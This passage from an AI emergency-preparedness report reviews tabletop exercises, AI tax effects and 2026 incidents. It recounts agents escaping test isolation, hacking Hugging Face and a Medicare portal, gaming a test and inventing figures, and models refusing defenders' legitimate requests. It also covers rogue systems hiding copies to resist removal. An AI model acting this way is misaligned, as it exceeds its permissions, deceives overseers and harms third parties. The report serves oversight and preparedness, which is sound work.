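| Ordinary spending | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Support for the unemployed | $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| **Deficit** | **$0** | **$500,000** | **$200,000** |

In this example, the economy can produce as much as before with fewer workers, but the government is short of money because it taxes profits less heavily than wages. It would have to tax the extra profits at 70% to close the gap in the middle column. New jobs narrow the gap a great deal, even at lower pay, because each one adds to revenue and reduces spending.

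The working paper finds that the effect on revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on how AI companies set their prices. If one company has a monopoly and charges employers nearly all of the $1.2 million they save, most of the gain becomes that company's profit, which the government can tax unless the company can move it abroad. If AI companies instead compete until they charge only what the AI costs to run, and employers compete as well, customers get most of the gain through lower prices, which leaves little profit to tax.

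The working paper notes that widespread price cuts could also make the federal debt harder to repay. The government owes a fixed number of dollars. If prices, incomes and therefore revenue all fell by 10%, the debt would be about 11% larger relative to revenue, even if the government borrowed nothing more.

In a separate exercise, about 50 specialists in finance, technology and economics met at the International Monetary Fund in Washington to simulate an AI-driven tax shortfall, according to iDNES.cz's *Horší než armáda robotů-zabijáků. Největší hrozbou AI může být výpadek daní*. They came from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND and the US Federal Reserve, and worked in six groups to examine the effects on taxes, public spending and growth.

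Some economists propose taxing computing power or tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Officials could measure either more easily than the number of jobs an AI system has replaced. But such a tax would also fall on a hospital using AI to help doctors, and a company could avoid it by running its models in another country. RAND therefore recommends that countries coordinate their AI taxes and trade measures.

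### Companies powerful enough to resist oversight

Players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling the most powerful AI could resist oversight, capture the political process and concentrate wealth until democratic government became unstable. This could get worse if wages shrink and the government comes to rely on taxing AI profits, because the companies it most needs to regulate would also be funding pensions and hospitals. A company paying a fifth of all tax could put strong pressure on the government by threatening to leave.

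A government could reduce this danger by spreading the tax base, keeping its own technical staff, and ensuring that essential services can change AI suppliers. It would have to do these things early, before it became too dependent on the companies to risk displeasing them.

Competition with China also limits what a government can do. Players found that adopting AI quickly to keep pace could increase instability at home, while slowing down could reduce US economic and geopolitical influence, and they saw no easy way to resolve this. Societal Warfare suggests that instability at home is also a geopolitical risk, because China could exploit an angry, unemployed population. Generous support for displaced workers might therefore let the United States adopt AI faster, though the tax example shows how hard it could be to pay for.

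### When business and civic leaders play

Business and Civil Society gives players a different set of powers. Without waiting for Congress, an employer can decide whether to dismiss its staff or move them to other work, and an insurer can refuse to cover a business that uses AI carelessly. But company and civic leaders can't impose sanctions, raise taxes or order another company to shut down a model.

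Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, set out what such leaders could do under existing law. They drew on published research, interviews with people in business and civil society, and five RAND exercises, so their conclusions rest on more than what players happened to say. They suggest three roles:

- **Managing risks directly.** AI developers, cloud companies and businesses with high-risk uses should have staff responsible for AI risk, a set route for raising concerns, and a documented argument that each system is safe enough. A smaller business could start by naming a responsible executive, listing its uses of AI, working out which are riskiest, and letting people override important decisions.
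- **Rewarding safety.** Large customers, investors and insurers could make good safety practices a condition of their business.
- **Keeping society stable.** Employers, unions, charities, professional bodies and community groups could plan for job losses, pay for retraining and give people reliable information about AI.

Relying on employers is a weak approach because each has a financial reason to let others act first. A company that keeps and retrains its staff may have higher costs than a competitor that dismisses them, and the competitor can later hire the retrained workers. If companies in an industry agreed to automate more slowly, they might break competition law. Employers can probably do much more retraining if a government shares the cost or requires the whole industry to contribute.

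Civic groups may be able to help more with trust. If people distrust both the government and AI companies, as the Societal Warfare players assumed, neither can easily counter a hostile message. Members of a union or church may still believe what it tells them. But its leaders would need to get accurate information quickly and be free to say that some of the complaints are justified. If they repeated official reassurances that later proved false, they could lose their members' trust too.

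## The AI agent incidents of 2026 compared with what had been rehearsed

In October 2025 RAND published its report on Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which AI agents that nobody controls attack the United States. Nine months later, agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. Developers have since disclosed more cases, some of which happened before that break-in. All did far less harm than the attack in the exercise, but they show how long a developer's warning can take to reach a victim and a government.

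### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards but meant to keep the models off the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

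Most of the agents already had the answers. They wrongly believed that the grading also checked how they had found the answers, so they kept attacking, which did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system that reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had told law enforcement but didn't know which AI model the attacker had used.

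OpenAI could have found the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, security staff opened an incident, but the leaders in charge didn't know the significance of what the team had seen. Staff fixed the service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

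OpenAI found the agents only after a security alert on 19 July, by which time they had administrator access to a cluster of its own research computers. The next day, it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from a conference talk by OpenAI.

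OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. In later updates, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the incident. Some agents had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's own customers' data was not affected.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

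Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in, which it had found while reviewing old runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
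- **11 September:** the agency's staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** they confirmed the flaw, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice it and at least 29 more to send the email, and the Australian government took the other nine. The delay left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner.

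### Other cases

Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters had reported it, although employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

OpenAI disclosed six more cases that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. In one, a model used someone else's access key without permission and then invented earnings figures. In another, a model put files on the public internet. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical.

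Other developers had incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### The two best-documented cases beside Robot Insurgency

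| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the cause, and how fast | The US government, in about a week | OpenAI, nine days after the attack began | OpenAI, up to eight weeks later |
| Was a foreign state suspected? | Yes, especially China | Hugging Face named no suspect | No, OpenAI's first email named its own model |
| Could the developer stop the system? | No known developer, and agents had spread worldwide | Yes, once it noticed | No sign that the agent still had access |
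| Harm | 26 deaths and disruption across the country | Some private data and credentials taken | Non-public files read |
| When governments learned | At once | Police by 16 July, and OpenAI's role by 21 July | 11 September, when agency staff saw the email OpenAI had sent the day before |

RAND's scenario was much more severe than these events, which is reasonable for an exercise about a national emergency. It also made attribution slightly too easy. Its fictional government confirms within a week that AI agents are responsible, although nobody claims them. In July, attribution took nine days, even though the developer had all the records and was willing to admit fault.

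The real incidents were also easier to end. The models were running in OpenAI's own tests, so the company could stop the runs and lock the main model away. The agents' aims were narrow, and OpenAI could read much of their reasoning afterwards. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know the agents' motives but had no evidence to work from. In July the agents were trying to pass a test, which would have been very hard to guess from outside. An analyst who saw hundreds of agents spend days breaking into a company would more likely have suspected espionage.

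### Attribution and the developer's word

Attribution was difficult, as the exercises had predicted. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and could reconstruct what the attacker had done, but it couldn't tell who was behind the attack. In Australia, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted that the victim might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

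The developer's own records were therefore the best evidence in both cases. This suggests that when a victim reports an attack by an unidentified AI system, every frontier developer should have to check promptly whether the system was its own. Players in Robot Insurgency did not ask for such a rule, though it would take little effort to follow. If OpenAI had checked within two days of Hugging Face's announcement, it would have found its agents by 18 July, before the alert that led it to them.

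Hugging Face also did not blame a foreign government while the culprit was unknown, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about retaliation against the wrong country. But nobody had died and the victim was a company, so the incident can't show how a cabinet would behave after an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency.

Exercises whose scenarios began inside an AI company also anticipated how much outsiders would depend on that company's account of events. On 28 July OpenAI said its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Its staff had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, and by October it had disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical. The July statement may well have been accurate, since these cases could all be less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but an official who took it to mean that the worst was known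 would have been too confident.

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and the two published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not the signs in May or the six days afterwards, when the agents were working their way into OpenAI's own systems.

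A wider investigation would be a huge task. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, and Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on it. Inspectors couldn't repeat that work, and they would learn little from checking a sample. If they checked 1,000 randomly chosen runs that OpenAI had cleared and found no break-ins, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the cleared runs contained one, but 0.3% of a billion runs is three million. They would learn more by slipping records of known break-ins into the data and seeing how many the company's search finds.

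### What the exercises mostly left out

RAND's exercises start with an expert briefing the players, so the right people already have the news. In Australia, the news took nine days to reach them. The AI Safety Institute heard on the ninth day, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute and pointed out that they would "get asked when they were advised".

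Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him as saying that staff saw a "technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact. Wanting the facts first is understandable, but Services Australia took the portal offline the day it confirmed the flaw, while it was still trying to find out what the agent had done. OpenAI now promises to notify victims before it fully understands an incident, and it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

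OpenAI's promises to the public are looser. Under the September framework, it publishes incidents within six business days if they are "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they need a closer look. Complicated cases, particularly those involving other organisations, go through a slower review. The deadlines are therefore weakest for cases like Medicare, where the victim was an outsider.

Governments may also want to keep incidents quiet. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in unless both sides agreed. That would give officials time to prepare, but it could also leave other agencies with similar portals unaware of the danger.

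In RAND's cabinet scenarios, the United States is usually responding to a threat from China or from an unknown attacker. In the best-documented cases of 2026, American companies' systems carried out the attacks, and one victim was an allied government. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, and Beijing had found the intrusion before OpenAI did, twelve weeks of silence would have looked like a cover-up. The US government might have been unable to explain an operation it didn't know about. The planned US–China incident channel would have been little help unless OpenAI had told Washington first.

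**Several companies and many victims at once.** The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation had one troubled developer, and the FlowGPT exercise did not add a second until turn 2. By October 2026, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A government might have to assess dozens of these notices from several companies with different standards for what counts as serious, and decide which ones a minister should see. Services Australia rated its case as low impact, which was fair given the damage but did not indicate how much the prime minister would care.

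**Defenders without AI.** Some players in every run of Robot Insurgency thought defenders would need their own AI. They didn't foresee that it might refuse to help. When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. It recommends that other organisations test and set up such a model before they need it. An American agency might be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model in a crisis that could involve China, so it would be sensible for its playbook to include arranging access to a less restricted American one.

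### How governments responded

Australia's response was more demanding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* describes the parliamentary hearing of 6 October, at which Kwon apologised. The government set up a taskforce, began reviewing its own IT systems and looked into whether OpenAI had broken the law. It is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar case in Australian government systems.

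In the United States, members of Congress reacted first. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar calling for mandatory disclosure and independent safety tests. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). House Democrats also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers.

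The White House preferred to work with the companies. Tucker's (2026) *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* reported that by early August it was discussing safety measures with them in private, which lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc". In September President Trump and technology executives agreed a voluntary accord. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the accord provides for outside auditors to assess the safety of AI systems and for regular meetings on good practice. Auditors might have asked why OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it understood what had gone wrong, but the tests resumed within days, so the auditors would have had to be there that week.

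Trump's AI task force took up incident reporting at its first meeting, on 15 October. It plans a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is responsible for the reporting procedures, according to the Turkish article *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* in Ekonomist. The task force also gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

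On 12 November the task force met again. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Such legal protection depends partly on the 2015 information-sharing law, which was about to expire. IBTimes UK noted that the administration had not announced any compulsory reporting.

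Voluntary reporting may work reasonably well while developers are embarrassed and under scrutiny. It is less likely to last, because a company that reports promptly gets bad publicity that a quieter competitor avoids. The German wiki case casts doubt on it even in the short term, since OpenAI stayed silent until journalists had the story.

### The companies' own rehearsals

It isn't clear whether any government or think tank has held an exercise because of these incidents. AI companies have been rehearsing, but they started before July. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists "incident readiness exercises" among the measures in Anthropic's safety policy as of November 2025.

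In October 2026, Axios reported on private "day after" planning. According to Tom's Hardware, the scenarios involve a rogue AI damaging banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. OpenAI described its own scenarios as "meant to help us prepare for a variety of circumstances".

These rehearsals cover, among other things, how to educate Congress after a major incident, because the planners expect Congress might try to slow or stop AI development. Congress would need technical advice in such a crisis, but the companies offering it would also be trying to protect their business, which is another reason for the government to have its own specialists.

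It would be more reassuring to know that the companies also practise the first days of a small incident. In such an exercise, an engineer would know that agents had been getting online, while the security team would know only that a service had failed. The players would have to decide whether to resume the tests and whom to call outside the company. OpenAI got the first decision wrong in July and the second wrong in August. It could also find it harder to act on what an exercise revealed, because it has reportedly split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

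## Proposals to make AI exercises a regular part of emergency planning

A weakness that players find in an exercise stays a weakness until somebody fixes it. Emergency planners therefore treat an exercise as one step in a cycle:

1. Officials write a plan.
2. The people who would carry it out exercise it.
3. Observers record where it failed.
4. Someone in authority gives each failure an owner and a deadline.
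5. The owner corrects the plan, or changes the rule or equipment that caused the failure.
6. The same people exercise the plan again to see whether the correction works.

The officials who played in the FlowGPT exercises had no agreed threshold for treating AI-assisted cyberattacks as a national crisis. In a working cycle of exercises and follow-up, the head of government's office might give the national cybersecurity agency three months to propose one. The agency would find out how many attacks are normal, and ministers would approve a threshold. The next exercise would include a slow rise in attacks to test whether anyone noticed when it passed the threshold.

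Shamir and colleagues reported the gap in July 2026, a year after Somani and colleagues reported a similar one in a study for RAND Europe. The earlier study found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both reports, so the later report is not independent confirmation of the earlier one. But the repeated finding suggests that recording the gap wasn't the difficulty. RAND Europe can tell a government that it lacks a threshold but can't order a ministry to write one, so the cycle stops at the fourth step. Other think tanks have the same problem, however good their after-action reports are.

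CISA got further because the agency that ran the exercises also owned the playbook.

### Three proposals for handling an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could cope with three emergencies: a company loses control of a system that is speeding up its own AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and users bypass the safeguards on an open-weight model to make biological weapons.

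The proposals divide preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating it to the right officials and responding to it. For scenarios involving a stolen or open-weight model, they focus mostly on prevention, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been stolen or released. This is a good reason to start some exercises earlier than most organisers do. If players first hear of a crisis when copies of a model have already spread worldwide, they are practising the stage at which they have the fewest options.

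Escalation may be the easiest part to neglect. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives an alarming report and doesn't know whom to tell. A senior official might also dismiss a warning that a model has become very good at AI research, because that doesn't sound dangerous. The first problem resembles the nine-day delay before OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in reached the Australian prime minister's office. A government could test for such delays cheaply by sending a fictional warning to its own hotline and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act. Only the few officials at the end of the chain would need to know in advance that it was a drill.

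To improve detection, Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. They also want auditors working inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. A new office would forecast dangerous capabilities, write the response plans and alert the President. They model it on the White House office for pandemic preparedness, which Congress created after COVID-19.

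Each plan would define the "red lines" that activate it, and would include flowcharts and contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. If a system was rapidly improving itself, the government would have 48 hours to stop its development, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together. Regular drills would train staff and test the procedures for weak points.

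Wasil and colleagues don't specify how often to hold the drills. Staff turnover could help set the frequency. If 30% of the trained staff leave each year, only 49% will remain after two years. New models may also make a plan out of date before the staff trained on it have left. An annual exercise for senior officials and a short notification drill every few months would therefore be a reasonable start.

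Somani and colleagues assign exercises mainly to developers. They recommend that companies write clear procedures for escalating a suspected loss of control and hold regular training exercises to make sure the procedures work. Governments would agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. They would also consider making companies report risks and incidents, and set up protected channels for employees who want to raise concerns.

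It makes sense to begin exercises inside the companies, because their staff will probably see the first signs of a crisis. But a company that runs and assesses its own exercise can decide which failures outsiders hear about. Letting a government observer attend would reduce this problem and would cost very little.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what happens after an AI system has escaped human control. It distinguishes accidents, in which systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial cases, in which a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

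For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic mechanisms that stop the systems at once and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices collapse. Adversarial cases call for deliberate steps of increasing severity, each needing approval from a higher authority. Officials would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He groups the measures into three classes:

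- **Class 0** measures affect at most one data centre, for example isolating a system or switching it off.
- **Class 1** measures restrict wider computing, networks or robots.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people.

His trigger for using such a measure is roughly that an incident threatens as much damage as the measure would do. This is a sensible starting point, but it also has to account for doubt about whether the threat is real. Suppose cutting off a country's cloud computing for a day would cost $5 billion and would prevent all the damage from a rogue system. If officials are certain that the system has escaped, they should act when it threatens more than $5 billion of damage. If they think there is only a 20% chance that it has escaped, the threatened damage would have to exceed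 $25 billion. An exercise could show whether ministers apply anything like this reasoning when a power company and an AI developer give them conflicting advice.

Gruetzemacher proposes no exercises, but parts of his framework need them. The choice of response depends on whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, and he does not say how officials would tell the difference. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have looked adversarial from outside, but they were trying to pass a test. An exercise could give players the evidence from that incident without the explanation and have them choose a response.

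He also argues that circuit-breakers can be deployed now with little political difficulty. This is probably true of a breaker that stops one system, but a large number of breakers would produce frequent false alarms. If 500 data centres each had a breaker that tripped by mistake once every 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the country would have about 438 false alarms a year, more than one a day. Operators might respond by switching the breakers off. Live tests at a few sites would show the false-alarm rate before anyone connected breakers across the country.

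The three proposals compare as follows:

| | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Red lines defined in each plan | Criteria that governments and developers still have to agree | Damage comparable to what the response would cause |
| Who leads | A new federal office, with the President making the largest decisions | Developers, safety institutes and government departments share the work | No named agency, but the harshest measures need the highest political approval |
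| Main powers | Stop development, secure weights and possibly nationalise some AI work | Require incident reports, while developers prepare containment | Shut down computing, networks and, at the extreme, power |
| Exercises | Regular drills | Regular training exercises | None proposed |
| Who takes part | Staff who would escalate and respond | Developers' staff | Not applicable |

These three proposals would work better together than separately. Somani and colleagues cover the company's first hours, Wasil and colleagues cover the path from the company to the President, and Gruetzemacher covers what to do if both have failed. None settles which existing American agency should be in charge. In a proposal about AI that automates AI research, IFP recommends giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly.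 IFP also wants the White House to set clear roles. Expanding the Center, which already works with developers, would probably be faster than creating a new office, but because the Center is a technical body, it would need help from agencies with experience of emergencies.

### What governments require so far

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to consider AGI but has not required exercises. In July 2025, Republican senator Rounds (2025) introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee. The defence act that became law on 18 December 2025 created a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

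The act required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and it must meet at least every three months. Its tasks include forecasting the path to AGI, assessing what adversaries might do with it, and writing a policy for the Pentagon's use of advanced AI. The assigned tasks don't include exercises, but the committee is free to hold them.

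It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. In March, a letter in Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) asked for a briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans. Banks suggested six subjects for the committee, all about China, including how China might sabotage American AI development and whether the United States could find secret Chinese data centres. These questions are important, but a committee that kept to them would not be prepared for an American model that escapes, which is closer to what happened four months later.

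The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The arrangement ends on 31 December 2027, so the committee would have little time to run an exercise, correct a plan and test it again.

A North Carolina congressman has proposed something much closer to the full cycle. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, with these duties:

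- hold classified and unclassified exercises on how advanced AI could cause a crisis, upset existing military plans or create opportunities;
- write response plans for those scenarios, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the companies that own large computing clusters;
- identify missing legal powers, relationships and staff that could prevent the plans from working.

The officer would also set measurable benchmarks for each duty. Annual reports to Congress would have to explain any benchmarks the Pentagon missed and how it planned to correct the problem. This would make someone responsible for fixing each gap, which think-tank exercises can't do. The amendment doesn't require the Pentagon to test a corrected plan in another exercise, but members of Congress could ask each year whether it had done so.

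The proposal's main weakness is that it covers only the Pentagon. In an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency, much of the work would fall to Homeland Security, state governments and private utilities, and a water company might not know the Pentagon's plan existed.

Harrigan offered the amendment in June 2026 to the House Rules Committee, which decides what members may vote on, so it was still far from becoming law. The House passed its defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would set up a programme to track and repair AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, and this programme could supply realistic material for exercises. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and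 Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

These planning provisions are a small part of what Congress asks of the Pentagon on AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2025 act and notes that many focus on speeding up adoption.

Outside the military, AI exercises would fit most naturally into the National Preparedness System, which American agencies use to identify risks, build the capabilities to deal with them and test those capabilities. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report didn't cover AI risks. The 2023 report also listed exercises among seven areas with significant gaps, so agencies weren't practicing enough even for familiar disasters. Adding AI to this system would bring it to the attention of professional exercise planners, but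 they would need money and technical help to run AI exercises well.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing doesn't show that Chinese officials have rehearsed for such incidents.

Other rules apply mainly to developers. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control and include duties to assess and reduce the risk. The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would do the same. But a company can assess a risk on paper without testing whether its night shift knows how to stop a model. Regulators could close this gap by asking companies for evidence from a recent exercise.

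The EU also has the cyber crisis arrangements that it tested in June 2026. RAND has proposed an AGI preparedness report for Europe, to be finished within six months if possible and presented to the heads of government at the European Council. If those leaders then played through one of the report's scenarios, they would be much more likely to notice which decisions the report had not assigned to anyone.

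Britain's AI Security Institute gained useful experience by helping to run the FlowGPT exercises for other governments. Gruetzemacher cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on gaps in how the UK government deals with loss of control. An exercise with British ministers would be a good way to learn which of those gaps matter most.

Governments may not do much more until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, argues that lasting international rules have more often followed disasters than foresight. The Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. Chatham House expects that an AI crisis could create a similar but narrow opportunity for new rules. If so, exercises are unlikely to produce major laws by themselves, but they could ensure that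 officials have a tested proposal ready when the opportunity comes. Without one, legislators may adopt a hastily drafted proposal.

### Objections to regular exercises

Some critics think the scenarios are too speculative to deserve officials' time. Wasil and colleagues partly invite this criticism, because one of their scenarios ends with an AI system possibly releasing pandemics and building nanomachines. They concede that this scenario is quite unlikely, but argue that a threat only has to be plausible to be worth preparing for. That is a fair point, but many threats are plausible and ministers have time to prepare for only some of them.

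Jackson offers a better reply. He expects a steady stream of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. In complex, closely connected systems, small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and safety devices can't prevent every accident. AI agents add complexity and act faster than people can follow. Jackson thinks the resulting incidents could cost from millions to billions of dollars, well short of a global catastrophe. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

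On this view, planners can start with an incident from 2026 and make it somewhat worse, for example by having the agent that entered the Medicare portal also shut down payments to hospitals. They don't need to settle whether superintelligence is coming. Officials would practise many of the same decisions as in a more extreme scenario, and sceptics would have much less reason to stay away. More extreme scenarios still deserve an occasional exercise, because some problems, such as an AI system that resists removal, would not come up otherwise.

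A second objection is that general emergency plans are enough. If an AI system cuts off a city's electricity, hospitals need generators and residents need water, just as they would after a storm. This is a strong argument for using existing plans to look after people, but the right way to recover can depend on the cause. After a storm, engineers restore power and networks as fast as they can. Gruetzemacher warns that doing this before removing a rogue AI system would bring the crisis back. The system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary devices, ready to restart when the networks return. He therefore suggests restarting computers in a restricted mode first so that they can be checked.

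General plans may also leave out who has the authority to make decisions. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages fill people's feeds. An AI annex to the general plan could answer these questions in a few pages. A separate plan would be worse, since local officials would have to work out which plan applied during an emergency.

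The complaint that organisations record lessons and then ignore them is harder to answer. More exercises could make the problem worse by producing longer lists of lessons. The four Robot Insurgency runs alone led to 19 key issues, capabilities and playbooks, and an official who received them all would probably start with the easiest.

It would help to choose three gaps after each exercise, name an official responsible for each, and begin the next exercise by testing those three. Reports to Congress like those Harrigan proposes would add some outside pressure. None of this guarantees that the gaps will be fixed, because the responsible officials may lack the money. If the same gap appears in two consecutive exercises, the official responsible should have to tell a minister or a legislative committee what is preventing a fix. An organisation that can't do this much would be better off spending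 the money on fixing the gaps than on another exercise.

A detailed list of the gaps found in an exercise could help an attacker, so governments have a good reason to classify some of it. But if only a few people with clearances can read the findings, the developers, utilities and local officials who have to make the changes may never see them. A workable compromise is a public report with a classified annex, as in the law on the Pentagon's steering committee. After an exercise, a government could publish the kind of problem, who is responsible and when they should fix it, while withholding technical details such as which make of water pump an attacker could control.

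Finally, developers may shape the plan to suit themselves. A company that expects to lose money during a shutdown will tend to prefer a high threshold for ordering one. It might also suggest scenarios in which its own staff solve the problem. But excluding developers would be a mistake. Gruetzemacher argues that without significant regulation, developers are probably the only ones who could stop an adversarial system before it spread beyond one data centre.

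It would be better to give developers a limited role. They can explain how their systems work and which measures would stop them, while officials choose the scenario and set the threshold. Inspectors, or engineers from a competing company, could then challenge the developers' technical claims, though a competitor has its own interests.

Government staff need enough expertise to notice a bad answer. Harrigan proposes sending the Pentagon's AGI specialists to work at leading AI companies and laboratories for at least 90 days at a time. They would learn a great deal, but some might hesitate to criticise a company or laboratory where they hope to work later. The group that sets the threshold should therefore include people with no prospect of such a job.

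### Who would have to take part

Many of the players in RAND's American exercises were analysts, who can work out that the government needs a way to stop a model quickly. They can't find out whether a company would obey, because nobody in the room has the power to give the order or carry it out. To test real authority, an exercise would need at least these people:

| Participant | What their presence would test |
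|---|---|
| The developer's engineer on duty, and the executive who could overrule them | Whether the company would stop a profitable system on uncertain evidence |
| The cloud company that hosts the system | Whether it can cut off one customer without harming others |
| The official who would request or order a shutdown, with a government lawyer | Whether the order would be legal |
| Operators of power, water and hospitals, with a state governor's staff | What a shutdown would do to residents |
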